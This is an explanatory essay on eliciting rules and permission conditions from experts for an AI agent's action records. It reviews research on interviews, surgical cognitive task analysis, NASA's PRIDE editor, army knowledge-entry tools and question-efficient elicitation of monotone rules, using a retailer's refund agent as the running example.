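Most experiments that compare these techniques come from software engineering, where analysts interview future users to find out what a program should do. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed these experiments and concluded that interviews, preferably structured, seem to be among the most effective techniques. Thinking aloud, ranking and card sorting (sorting cards labelled with concepts into piles) tended to be less effective. The analyst's experience did not appear to matter.

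The evidence behind these conclusions is thin. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started with 564 publications and could use 26, which reported 30 studies. Those studies covered 43 techniques and 50 outcome measures, so few comparisons were repeated. The reviewers could not do a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from similar experiments. They used a method closer to counting votes, in which confidence in a result went up if two roughly similar studies found effects in the same direction.

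How similar the studies had to be was a matter of judgement. In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos treated two techniques for building hierarchies of concepts as one because they differed only in how many branches each level could have. After adding 13 studies to the earlier 30, they still found interviews to be the most effective technique in most situations. But they no longer found support for the earlier conclusion that unstructured interviews take as long as laddering, in which the practitioner arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They could not obtain another 14 publications that might have been relevant. Davis and colleagues call their own findings preliminary because most of the underlying studies had not been replicated.

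If the finding on experience holds, the retailer could have a team leader do the interviews from a list of questions, but later work by some of the same researchers makes the finding less certain. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López examined five experiments on interviewing. In two of them, the experimenters suggested that the interviewers' experience might have affected the results, but they had not tested this. Carrizo and colleagues therefore list experience among the factors that future experiments should measure. They also note that structured interviews did better overall than unstructured ones, though this is based on only four earlier experiments.

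Outside software engineering, *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990) compared structured interviews, thinking aloud, card sorting and laddering in two fields where experts classify things, with eight experts in each. Thinking aloud was the least efficient, which supports using it sparingly. In a further experiment, people who knew nothing about a field went through the same techniques and produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An elicitor could presumably write a believable refund record the same way, without speaking to a clerk. A record's plausibility is therefore weak evidence that it describes the work done at the desk, and entries an outsider would never have guessed are better evidence that the interviews worked.

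### How much experts leave out

The comparisons don't show how much of a practitioner's knowledge even a good interview recovers. Measuring that requires a reference list of what the practitioner could have said, and few studies have one. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 73 studies that used interviews and two that compared interviews with a gold standard for a procedure. Most of the numbers here come from three small studies of surgeons.

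Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think out loud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards, the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and an investigator reviewed the films and questioned them in detail. From the answers, the researchers compiled a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, then scored the films against both.

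The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61 per cent of the steps, and the other two mentioned 46 and 50 per cent. The scores fell to 50, 30 and 26 per cent when the researchers counted only the steps that the surgeons explained how to do. Their scores for decisions were 43, 25 and 38 per cent, but these are approximate because the paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The surgeons' department considered all three outstanding teachers.

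*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) used a similar design for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. Three surgeons taught it on film and then took part in interviews. Three others also gave interviews to help build the reference list, which had 46 items. While teaching, the first three surgeons left out on average:

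| Kind of item | On the list | Left out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

In the interview, the surgeons first described the operation without prompting and covered an average of 20 of the 46 items, or 44 per cent. Prompting raised the average to 31 items, or 66 per cent, which still left out a third of the list. The 73 per cent for decisions comes from three surgeons and a list of five decisions, so one decision changes a surgeon's score by 20 percentage points.

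The third procedure was the insertion of a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged section of the artery in the thigh. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe it. Four did so from memory, five had surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a full cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons without aids left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. Clark and colleagues report that the interview produced a description about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon had the interview, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from that surgeon's own ability to explain things.

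In the colonoscopy and cricothyrotomy studies, which were also small, the researchers built their reference lists from the same kind of interview they were evaluating and combined several surgeons' accounts. Some of what a surgeon "omitted" may therefore have been a colleague's habit that he doesn't share. Teaching also differs from reporting, because a good teacher may leave things out to avoid overwhelming a beginner. Sullivan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking for a full account again after the procedure. A returns clerk's work is more verbal than surgery, so she may well leave out less. The percentages don't apply to her work, but all three studies found large gaps, and the gaps in decisions were at least as large as those in actions. Permission conditions and escalation triggers are decisions, so interviews may leave out many of them too.

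Some evidence suggests that recovering the omissions is worth the effort. Campbell and colleagues merged their six surgeons' accounts into teaching material and randomly assigned 26 students and junior surgeons to learn from it or from the usual course. On a 19-point practical test, the group taught with the new material scored 17.8 and the other group scored 15.1. Scores on a written test did not differ significantly. The learners also rated their confidence in 14 skills, and the largest gap was in recognising when not to operate, at 9.0 against 5.1 out of 10. That result is encouraging for permission conditions, but it measures only confidence, and the group sizes in the table of ratings don't match those in the rest of the paper.

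According to *Human-Intensive Techniques* (Patel and Shortliffe, 2014), some of the rules of thumb that lead experts to skip steps are common to a profession, and others are an individual's own invention. Interviewing a clerk's colleagues won't reveal a shortcut that only she uses, and clerks who all use the same shortcut may all leave out the same step. An elicitor therefore needs to interview more people and gather other kinds of evidence.

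### More people, and recordings of the work

Researchers have not agreed on how many people to interview. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because research in other fields suggested that two to five were enough, but they did not know whether this held for surgery. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for more than 15, or for continuing until new interviews add nothing, and allows three to six months.

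The time required will probably decide the matter for most companies. The colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours for one procedure and three surgeons. Sullivan and colleagues also cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. A retailer could hardly spend that long on every tool its agent has. It could reserve several long interviews for refunds and refusals, use short structured ones for the rest, and estimate later how many rules are still missing.

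Recordings make each interview more productive because they give the practitioner something to react to. The investigator in the colonoscopy study used the films to decide what to ask. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes a variation in which experts comment on videos of novices performing the task. It recommends instructors as the experts, since they are often better at naming the signs that a trainee is doing well or badly. An experienced clerk may find it hard to say what she does, but she will probably notice at once when a trainee in a screen recording refunds the wrong card. The retailer would have to remove customers' details from the recordings and get the trainees' consent.

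Even without a recording, it helps to interview people where they work. In the shunt study, instruments and visual aids made surgeons' descriptions of the steps more complete. For the clerk, the equivalent is a test order on the till.

### Inferring rules from recorded decisions

A more radical remedy is to work out the rules from what the expert did instead of relying on her explanation. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. They used an existing collection of 700 short conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers who collected the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework for responding to mistakes.

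Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had it list the steps in the experts' thinking. They then compared this list with the framework from the interviews. When GPT-4o wrote replies to new mistakes, those that used the inferred steps scored about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale than those that used the framework. When people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies, with 85 to 99 participants in each group, those given the inferred steps came about half a point closer to the experts' scores than those given the framework. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations were no better than the framework, so the improvement came from the recorded replies.

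The title overstates these results. Most of the inferred list's advantage was in how caring the replies were. The difference in usefulness, meaning whether a reply helps the pupil find the mistake, was not statistically significant in either test. The inferred list included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas encouragement was one of ten options in the interview framework. The framework's format may therefore explain the gap as much as anything the four experts failed to say.

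The scoring raises a bigger doubt. GPT-4o rated the replies with inferred guidance 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies and 0.72 points higher than its own unguided replies. The experts therefore scored only about 0.04 points higher than a model with no guidance. Either the experts had little to add or the scale doesn't capture their expertise, and in both cases the scale is a poor measure of how well anyone has explained that expertise.

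At the retailer, a language model could help the elicitor find patterns in the refund history. In two years of refunds, it might find that clerks usually accept returns up to day 33 from customers with many past orders. The elicitor can then ask a clerk whether this is true, why, and what happened in the cases that don't fit. The clerk may never have noticed the pattern, and confirming or rejecting it is much easier for her than describing it unprompted.

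The records also have gaps that no model can fill. They contain the amount and date but not the reattached tag or the customer's nervousness. A refusal at the counter may leave no entry, so the model would learn mostly from requests that succeeded. Even a correctly inferred rule would need the manager's permission.

### Recording disagreement

Experienced people may disagree about how to interpret a case as well as about which rule to follow. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (2023) analysed 64 interviews with anaesthetists about four simulated emergencies and found that individuals differed in how they managed the same case and in how they interpreted it. Similarly, two clerks may follow the same rule about damaged goods but disagree about whether a scratched kettle is damaged.

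Medical educators usually try to remove such differences. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, found seven articles that described how researchers elicited knowledge from experts, and in all seven the researchers interviewed more than one expert. Some then used a modified Delphi process, in which experts respond in rounds until they converge, and others used document reviews or discussion. A single agreed procedure makes sense for teaching, because students need one safe way to operate. But a manager setting an agent's permissions needs to know where practitioners differ, and a single procedure can hide that. The clerks might agree on a compromise that none of them has the authority to approve, or the most senior person's view might prevail.

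If one clerk allows ten days' grace after the 30-day return limit and another allows none, averaging their answers gives a five-day grace period that neither clerk uses and that has no reason behind it. A majority vote could discard the answer that matters, for instance if two clerks would refuse a late return of a faulty toaster and only the compliance officer knows that the law may entitle the customer to a refund.

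The elicitor should put the same concrete case to each person separately and write down the answer, the reason and a real occasion when it came up. For example, a customer brings back a £45 lamp on day 20 with a gift receipt and no order number:

| Who | Answer | Reason | Last occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, city branch | Refund in cash | The receipt proves that someone paid | Last week |
| Clerk, airport branch | Store credit only | Thieves return stolen goods with found receipts | Twice last month |
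| Supervisor | Store credit, or cash if the lamp is faulty | She believes this is the policy | Cannot recall one |

The reasons often show what kind of disagreement it is. If the two clerks imagined different lamps, one sealed and one used, the record only needs another condition. If the airport branch has more theft, both clerks could be right, and the rule should depend on the branch. Checking the supervisor's answer against the written policy takes a few minutes. If the clerks still disagree about the same lamp in the same branch, the company has no rule, and the returns manager has to make one.

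Campbell and colleagues made this information easier to keep by having each surgeon review the document made from his or her own interview before the researchers merged the documents. All the surgeons then reviewed the merged version. A retailer can do the same and attach the individual answers to the action record, so that whoever changes the rule later can see the objections. The agent should ask first until the manager has decided about the lamp.

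## Tools that lead a practitioner through preconditions, effects and resources

An interview depends on how well the elicitor asks questions and how much time the practitioner has. A program can ask every practitioner the same kinds of questions about every action and save the answers in a form that other software can use. Engineers working for NASA designed such a program for spacewalk planners in 2010.

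### Questions about a spacewalk

Flight controllers write the procedures that astronauts follow on the International Space Station. To combine these procedures into a plan, a planning program needs information on how long each one takes, what it uses, what must be true beforehand and what it changes. The controllers know all this but have little or no understanding of automated planning. Bonasso and Boddy (2010), in *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts*, propose getting this information from them through a series of questions in PRIDE, an editor for writing such procedures.

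Their main example is a short procedure in which an astronaut unbolts a light from the outside of the station and puts it in a bag. The controller goes through these steps:

1. She picks the procedure from a list. It is called "extract item to bag".
2. She picks its intent from a list of goals in near-plain English, in this case "crew has extracted object to bag". The stored vocabulary specifies what kinds of thing belong in that sentence, so PRIDE can enter a crew member, an object and a bag as parameters.
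3. PRIDE asks whether the procedure needs any tools and shows the available ones as a tree. She picks a power grip tool.
4. PRIDE asks about preconditions. Should the crew member possess any items? She ticks the bag and the grip tool. Does anyone or anything have to be in the same place? She picks the crew member and the object.
5. She narrows the parameter types with drop-down menus, so that "station object" becomes one particular type of external light.
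6. PRIDE asks about side effects, including whether the bag will contain an item at the end. She ticks the object.
7. She enters the duration, 12 minutes. For a journey along the handrails she could choose a formula based on distance instead.
8. She describes the action in a sentence of her own.

PRIDE then writes the action in PDDL, a standard language for planning programs. In slightly tidied notation, with shorter variable names, the result is:

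```
(:durative-action extract-item-to-bag
  :parameters (?astronaut - crew ?light - ceta-light ?bag - oru-bag
               ?grip - power-grip-tool ?place - area)
  :duration (= ?duration 12)
  :condition (and (at start (located ?astronaut ?place))
                  (at start (located ?light ?place))
                  (at start (possessed-by ?bag ?astronaut))
                  (at start (possessed-by ?grip ?astronaut)))
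  :effect (and (at end (extract-item-to-bag ?astronaut ?light ?bag))
               (at end (contained-by ?light ?bag))))
```

The controller never sees the code. The four conditions come from the answers about possession and place, and the last effect comes from the tick in step 6.

She can also build larger actions from smaller ones. To retrieve a light, the astronaut must have a bag, be where the light is, and extract it. PRIDE stores the first two as goals, meaning situations to bring about by any suitable action. If the astronaut already has a bag, the planner leaves out picking one up. If he is standing on the station's robotic arm, he rides to the light instead of climbing along the handrails. A retailer could use goals the same way. The goal "the company has the item back" could be met by a courier collecting the item or by the customer bringing it to a shop, and the clerk would not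 have to describe every return method in advance.

### Closed questions in place of open ones

The most important design choice, in steps 4 and 6, is to use closed questions, which the controller answers by choosing from a list. Bonasso and Boddy base these questions on common conditions such as location, possession and containment. They considered asking what conditions must be true for the procedure to apply, but decided against it because the question is open-ended.

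They don't compare closed questions with open ones, but there are good reasons to choose closed ones. A controller asked what must be true would probably not mention that the astronaut needs a bag to put the light in, because everyone she works with takes that for granted. Without that condition, the planner could send the astronaut out with no bag. Closed questions bring out these obvious conditions, which interviews about skill and difficult cases tend to miss. Their answers also need no interpretation, because the controller ticks specific items, such as the grip tool. If she instead said "he has to have his kit with him", somebody would have to work out which items she meant and translate the answer into code, a job that people now sometimes give to language models.

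The disadvantage of closed questions is that they reveal only the kinds of condition their designers thought of. According to *Procedure Automation* (Schreckenghost, Bell and colleagues, 2018), every NASA spacewalk requires two astronauts outside and at least one more crew member inside or on Earth. One astronaut could presumably unbolt a light alone, so this requirement is a permission condition. Questions about location, possession and containment would not reveal it, and the finished action does not include it.

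In a follow-up, *Ontological Models To Support Planning Operations*, Bonasso, Boddy and colleagues do separate physical constraints from rules that people have chosen. Coolant stops flowing when its pump loses power, which is a physical constraint. A flight rule that forbids some ways of controlling the robotic arm near structures is an operational choice that a human order can override. They treat such rules mostly as a matter for the planning software, separate from the description of the station.

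PRIDE also has something like authority tiers. Whoever writes a procedure marks each instruction as manual only or as one the software may carry out, and can require a human witness to approve the result before the software continues. Approving a step after it has been carried out works if someone can reverse it, but would not work for a £600 refund because the money would already be gone.

### What the questions cost and what they miss

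The questions require a set of written procedures and a vocabulary that already contains the bag, the light, the tools and the relations between them. Bonasso and Boddy spent a year constructing both. *Enhancing NASA's Procedure Representation Language to Support Planning Operations*, by Bonasso, Boddy and Kortenkamp (2009), describes early work on planning. They studied a typical scenario with two groups of flight controllers, identified its resources, constraints and smaller procedures, and generated plans by hand equivalent to the controllers' own.

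The vocabulary also continued to take most of the effort. For one planning project, Bonasso and colleagues estimated that describing the actions was only about 20 per cent of the modelling work. They therefore built a second editor, PRONTOE, so that flight controllers could maintain the vocabulary themselves. Bell, Bonasso and colleagues report in *PRONTOE* that after two years' work with controllers, the vocabulary held 283 classes of object and 897 individual objects but still covered only part of the station. The controller responsible for the station's motion spent an afternoon looking for gaps that would matter in daily use and found, among other things, that he could not describe equipment inside the station that connects to equipment outside.

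The team reduced the typing by importing equipment lists from two existing NASA databases. A retailer would have a far smaller vocabulary and could similarly import the names of orders, payments and items from its order system. When a change by one group of controllers affects another group's part of the model, PRONTOE notifies the second group, which can reject the whole change. The retailer could give its loyalty-scheme team the same right over any entry about points.

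The questions themselves are weak on timing. Bonasso and Boddy had not yet worked out how to ask about it, so they treated every condition as something that must be true beforehand. The astronaut needs the grip tool for as long as he is unbolting the light, but the code requires him to have it only at the start. A planner following this code could give the tool to a colleague a minute later. Card refunds have a similar problem, since the customer's account has to be open when the money arrives, which may be days after the agent sends it.

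The treatment of resources is also incomplete. Bonasso and Boddy want to record whatever a procedure requires, produces or consumes, but their steps prompt the controller only for tools and time, not for supplies that run down.

They expect the set of questions to "quickly become too restrictive" as the models grow. Their solution is to let users edit the action directly, with many more checks to catch mistakes. The same two companies built a constraint checker, *ConCEPT*, into PRIDE. It provides some such checks for procedures, and its developers discussed the design with flight controllers.

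Conductor, a later tool, requires less information from the user. Bryce, Bonasso and colleagues describe it in *In-Situ Domain Modeling with Fact Routes*. It displays a plan like a metro map, with the steps running down the page and each fact drawn as a coloured line. The user marks where a fact becomes true, which steps need it and where it stops being true. In a recipe for coffee, the line "water in place" runs from adding the water to waiting for the coffee to brew. If the user deletes the step that puts the brewer on the cup, every later step that needs the brewer turns red. The program also flags conditions that may be missing, which the user can confirm or dismiss. This approach deals with part of the timing problem and lets people start with an incomplete description. Bryce and colleagues acknowledge that asking for every precondition and effect would give more information, but they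 think it would be harder to use and lead to more errors. They show the coffee recipe and part of a spacewalk as examples, and report no trial with users.

### Later tests of PRIDE

The 2010 paper describes a design that was still being programmed. A working version, the PRIDE Planning Wizard, followed, but the published reactions are mostly about the vocabulary editor. Bonasso and colleagues report favourable first impressions from demonstrations. Bell and colleagues describe first user trials in which spacewalk controllers generally approved of the editor. In the same trials, a robotics controller doubted that her team would use it for procedures, but she saw other uses for it. These opinions don't show whether anyone's list of preconditions was complete.

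Later tests included measurements but addressed a different question. Schreckenghost and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 11 people sent spacecraft commands by hand, using either PRIDE or an imitation of the station's existing electronic procedures. PRIDE cut the average completion time by about half. Nobody made a command error with PRIDE, while all but one person did with the other display. Another study, with 27 people, compared manual and partly automated use of PRIDE. Preliminary results suggested that automation saved time and reduced workload without making people less aware of what was happening.

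Participants in both studies carried out finished procedures and did not supply any preconditions, so the halved completion time is not evidence that the questions work. The people who write NASA procedures also differ from returns clerks in that they are usually engineers, scientists or mathematicians, though many have never programmed.

### Army officers who entered their own knowledge

Better evidence on whether practitioners can enter knowledge themselves comes from two experiments at a US Army laboratory in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in August 1999. The US defence research agency DARPA had funded several teams to build programs that criticise a "course of action", an outline of how a military unit might carry out its mission. Two of the teams then asked officers to extend their programs.

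Gil (2001), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Large Knowledge Bases*, reports on EMeD, an editor for the EXPECT framework. Programs in EXPECT divide a problem into smaller ones, each with its own method, and EMeD analyses how the methods depend on one another. If an officer writes a method that compares the strength available for a task with the strength required, but no method calculates the available strength, EMeD flags the gap and drafts the opening of the missing method. EMeD bases its prompts on the methods already entered, whereas PRIDE's questions cover a few topics that its designers chose in advance, although earlier answers affect some of those questions. At the returns desk, a clerk who entered "refund damaged goods in full" might next be asked who decides whether goods are damaged.

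The team first tried EMeD on 12 people, from experienced knowledge engineers to two users with no formal training in computing. Training took two hours for knowledge engineers and seven and a half for project assistants. Participants asked for so much help with syntax that the team added an editor for building methods by pointing and clicking.

Four officers took part in the main experiment, after eight hours of training. Each did four tasks with EMeD and four comparable ones with a version that looked the same but gave no guidance about gaps. Two tasks in each set required changing an existing method, for example so that a calculation for "destroy" missions would work for any mission, and two required writing new methods. The officers could not ask for hints. On average they completed almost twice as many tasks with guidance, and nobody completed one of the harder tasks without it. They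 also finished the easier tasks faster with guidance.

This is the strongest of these results, because the only difference between the two versions was the guidance. But only four officers took part, one with a different background from the rest, and Gil did not think a significance test appropriate. The researchers checked the entries by hand, and the officers had to run test problems and confirm that the answers were right, but these checks did not produce an error rate. Gil concedes that the team's studies did not thoroughly evaluate the finished knowledge bases. The officers also had trouble starting a task when EMeD did not point them to a particular place, which is another reason to give practitioners specific questions instead of an empty form.

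Disciple-COA, the other team's program, learned rules from examples. In *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base*, Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues describe how an expert teaches it to judge a plan's security. For a specific plan, the expert writes a question in ordinary English, such as whether an enemy reconnaissance unit is present, and answers it. The program can't interpret the sentence, so it proposes formal explanations, for instance that the unit belongs to the enemy and that its task counts as collecting intelligence. The expert picks the right ones. From this example the program makes a rule with two versions of its condition, one that covers only the example and one that covers everything of the same general type. It then applies the rule to other cases, and the expert accepts or rejects the results, which narrows down the correct condition. As in PRIDE, the expert chooses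 from a list and does not write code.

Four military experts with no knowledge engineering experience had about 16 hours of training. Each then taught the system for about three hours, adding 28 tasks and 26 rules without significant help from engineers. That is one rule every seven minutes, or about one every 44 minutes including training. However, the experts began with a complete vocabulary and a model of how to criticise a plan, so they did not have to decide which questions mattered. The system scored 74 per cent for usability on a questionnaire they completed afterwards.

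Tecuci and colleagues do not report how often an officer's own rule was wrong. Their scores come from a separate evaluation of the full program, which the developers had largely built. A panel of experts marked the program's answers. It scored about 82 per cent when its marks were divided by the number of answers it gave, the best result of the four programs evaluated. On another measure it scored 115 per cent, because it earned marks for answers that the examiners had not listed.

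Both teams tested their own tools, and neither compared closed questions with open ones. Gil concludes that people without programming skills can add relatively small amounts of knowledge after less than a day's training. The officers in the Disciple experiment spent five times as long in training as in teaching the program. For a dozen refund rules, a retailer would probably spend less by having an elicitor read out the questions and fill in the form while the clerk answers than by training the clerk to use such a tool.

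### The refund record, completed

The retailer's version of NASA's questions needs only a few relations: who has the item, which account the money goes to, what an order or a stock list contains, and what an action uses up. It also needs two follow-up questions that the NASA design lacks. After each condition, the elicitor asks, "Would the system pay anyway?" If it would, the answer is a permission condition, and if not, a precondition. The elicitor also asks when the condition has to be true. Part of the session might go like this:

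| Closed question | Clerk's answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have the item when the money goes out: customer, courier, warehouse or shop? | Warehouse or shop, but the system would pay anyway | Permission condition |
| Which card may receive the money: the one that paid, or any card? | The one that paid, though the system accepts others | Permission condition |
| When must the card account be open: when you press refund, or when the money arrives? | When it arrives, or the payment comes back | Precondition with a time |
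| If the order has had a refund before, does your limit apply to each refund or to the total? | The total | Authority tier |
| After the refund, does the list of stock for sale contain the item? | Yes, straight away | Side effect |
| Who is busy while a refund waits for approval, and for how long? | The supervisor, about five minutes | Resource |

The fifth question applies NASA's question about the bag to a stock list. If the clerk were asked an open question about what else happens when she presses refund, she would probably mention the confirmation e-mail. She has no reason to think of the stock list, because she puts broken goods on a separate shelf and a colleague corrects the list at closing time. If an agent refunds a faulty kettle at nine in the evening, nobody is there to correct the list, and the website may sell the kettle again overnight. An engineer might find the stock update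 in the system's documentation, but not the closing-time correction that has kept it harmless. The agent therefore has to mark each returned item as "on hold" until someone inspects it.

The last question reveals a limit that the desk has never reached. Each refund approval takes a supervisor five minutes, so she could approve twelve an hour if she did nothing else, but she says she can spare only fifteen minutes, enough for three. The clerks rarely send her more than two an hour, so they would be unlikely to mention approvals if asked what runs short on a busy day. An agent that handles online requests for every branch could send her thirty. Like the astronaut's grip tool, which only one person can use at a time, the supervisor is a limited resource, and the record has to include how many requests she can take.

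After the closed questions, the elicitor should ask an open one: "If all of this were true, when would you still refuse?" The clerk now remembers the coat with the reattached tag. None of the closed questions covered the condition of the goods, so the elicitor adds one about it for the next clerk. The agent can't examine a coat, so the record also needs a new parameter for the result of an inspection by whoever receives the coat.

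With the answers from the earlier interviews added, the completed record looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Who described it | Who permitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund to a card; store credit and replacements have their own records | Clerk | Returns manager |
| Parameters | Order number, item, amount, reason, inspection result | Clerk, engineer | Returns manager |
| Preconditions | The order exists; the original payment went through; no earlier refund for this item; the card account is open when the money arrives | Engineer, clerk | Not needed |
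| Permission conditions | No more than 30 days since delivery; the shop or warehouse has the item; it passed inspection; the money goes to the card that paid | Clerk, compliance officer | Returns manager |
| Effects | The customer gets the money and an e-mail; the system cancels loyalty points and lists the item for sale, so the agent must put it on hold | Clerk, engineer | Returns manager |
| Resources | At most £5,000 in refunds a day; at most three approval requests an hour | Returns manager, supervisor | Returns manager |
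| Authority tier | Up to £200 in total per order: acts alone. Above £200 and up to £1,000: asks first. Above £1,000: never | Written policy, clerk | Returns manager |
| Escalation rule: trigger | More than £200; the names on card and order differ; a faulty item after 30 days; a gift receipt without an order number | Clerks, compliance officer | Provisional |
| Escalation rule: recipient | The supervisor on duty | Clerk | Provisional |
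| Escalation rule: information | The amount, both names, the serial number, the reason for asking | Supervisor | Provisional |
| Escalation rule: no answer | The clerk would offer store credit at closing time | Clerk | Nobody yet |

The manager has kept the limit at £200, so the agent will ask about a £205 refund even though staff at the desk would approve it. She has not signed the last row because the clerk's solution assumes a customer at the counter and a shop about to close, but the agent will also serve people online.

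## Choosing the next question so that fewer are needed

The closed questions about refunds filled one action record. The retailer's agent may have 20 actions, and a vocabulary for describing returns might contain 30 facts, such as "the item is faulty" or "the customer has an account". Each fact can be required, forbidden or irrelevant as a precondition of an action, and the action can make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Every pair of action and fact therefore has nine possibilities, so even ten facts allow 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, descriptions of a single action.

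Two questions with three possible answers settle each pair of an action and a fact, so the elicitor doesn't have to go through the descriptions one by one. But 20 actions and 30 facts make 600 pairs, and a clerk would need ten hours to answer the 1,200 questions at half a minute each. Most of her answers would be "irrelevant", and she would have no chance to mention numerical limits or conditions that matter only in combination. The elicitor needs questions whose answers also settle several other questions.

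### Finding a limit by halving

According to the refund record, the shop or warehouse must have the item before any money goes out. Suppose the clerks then mention an unwritten exception. When something cheap arrives broken, they refund it and tell the customer to keep it. The elicitor starts a separate record for this action and needs to know the highest price at which it applies. If that price could be any whole number of pounds from 1 to 100, there are 100 candidates.

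Bisection means asking about the middle of the range and discarding the half that the answer rules out. A clerk whose limit is £40 says no to £50, yes to £25, yes to £37, no to £43, yes to £40 and no to £41, which leaves only £40. Some limits take seven questions, but none takes more, because seven yes/no answers can distinguish 2^7 = 128 candidates. Working upwards from £1 would take about 40 questions for this clerk.

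Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, similarly uses bisection to find the borderline between options that a person would sort as good and as bad. The thesis advises against asking people for such values directly, since they may hesitate and then give an arbitrary figure. People find it easier to judge a case, so the elicitor should ask, "A £50 lamp arrived broken. Would you let the customer keep it?" rather than "What is your limit?" If the clerk has no real opinion about £40 as against £41, there is also little point in finding the limit to the nearest pound, and four questions are enough when working in steps of £10.

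### Rules in which more risk never helps

Bisection works because a higher price never makes it easier to justify giving an item away. The same reasoning applies to combinations of yes/no factors. Suppose clerks watch for five mild warning signs in an online return: the account is less than a month old, the customer has already had a refund that month, the courier left the parcel in a locker, the item cost over £100, and the box has been opened. The elicitor wants to know which combinations should make the agent ask a person before paying the refund. Each sign may be present or absent, so there are 2^5 = 32 combinations.

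A rule is monotone if adding a warning sign can never make the refund more acceptable. Under such a rule, if the clerk wants a person to check a return with a new account and an opened box, she must also want a check when other signs are present too, so one answer settles eight cases. If she would let the agent pay when the only signs are the locker and the price, the agent may also pay when the only sign is one of those two or when there are no signs, so that answer settles four cases.

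How many questions this saves depends on the rule. If only the price matters, two well-chosen questions settle all 32 cases. The clerk would let the agent pay when the other four signs are all present, and she would want a check when the price is the only sign. For the worst case there is an exact figure, which Selezneva and Liu (2019), in *Learning of monotone functions with single error correction*, derive from results by Korobkov and Hansel. With n yes/no factors, the number of questions that is always enough is

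C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. For five factors this gives C(5, 2) + C(5, 3) = 10 + 10 = 20.

Some rules do need all 20 questions. Suppose the clerk wants a check whenever three or more signs are present. The elicitor can't infer that a return with two signs is acceptable, because that would require an acceptable return with more signs, and there are none. It must therefore ask about all ten cases with two signs. It must also ask about all ten with three, because no return with fewer signs needs a check. *Competitive learning of monotone Boolean functions* (2014) states that a monotone rule is fixed only once every borderline case on both sides is known.

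Hansel showed in the 1960s that 20 is also enough. He divided the cases into chains in which each case adds one sign to the case before it. With five factors there are ten chains. If the elicitor finishes the short chains first, the answers leave at most two open cases in each longer chain.

| Yes/no factors | Cases | Most questions a monotone rule can need |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 20 |
| 7 | 128 | 70 |
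| 11 | 2,048 | 924 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 352,716 |

With 20 factors, monotonicity alone still leaves too many questions. Grouping detailed factors under broader ones and asking about each group separately helps. *Interactive Learning of Monotone Boolean Functions* (Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues, 1996) applied Hansel's method to a radiologist's reading of breast X-rays. The method had to recover two rules over 11 features, one for recommending a biopsy and one for suspecting cancer, so the worst case was 2 × 924 = 1,848 questions. The researchers grouped the features into five broad factors, two of which summarised three and five features respectively. According to a later account by Kovalerchuk and a colleague, 36 answers were enough for both rules, and the conversation took less than an hour.

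The two rules also required fewer questions because they were nested. A radiologist who suspects cancer always recommends a biopsy, so one who answers yes to suspicion doesn't need to be asked about biopsy. Authority tiers are nested in the same way. If the agent must never pay in some case, it may not pay alone in that case either, so the elicitor doesn't need to ask.

### The monotone method applied to grant proposals

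In the later account, *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) want to give a language model an expert's own decision rule so that it doesn't have to guess one. In their main example, a research team decides whether to write a grant proposal based on seven yes/no factors, including whether the project fits the call, the budget works and the team has partners. The answers can combine into 128 cases.

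Four answers settle 83 of the 128 cases. The expert rejects a project that has four strengths but no partners, no compliance plan and no impact analysis, which settles 16 cases. She accepts one that lacks only organisational readiness and a sound budget, which settles four more. She then rejects a project that is strong on everything except its fit with the call. This settles another 56, because every other project with a poor fit must then be rejected too. Her fourth answer, a "yes", settles seven. The example stops there, with 45 cases open. Kovalerchuk and Fegley point out that these lie close to the boundary between yes and no, so each remaining question would probably settle fewer cases.

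They also had Perplexity, a search service built on several language models, draft 20 yes/no questions and group them under seven broader ones. The questions and groups were reasonable, but when they asked how to combine the answers, Perplexity gave only generic formulas such as a majority vote. It had no way to find out which formula the team would accept.

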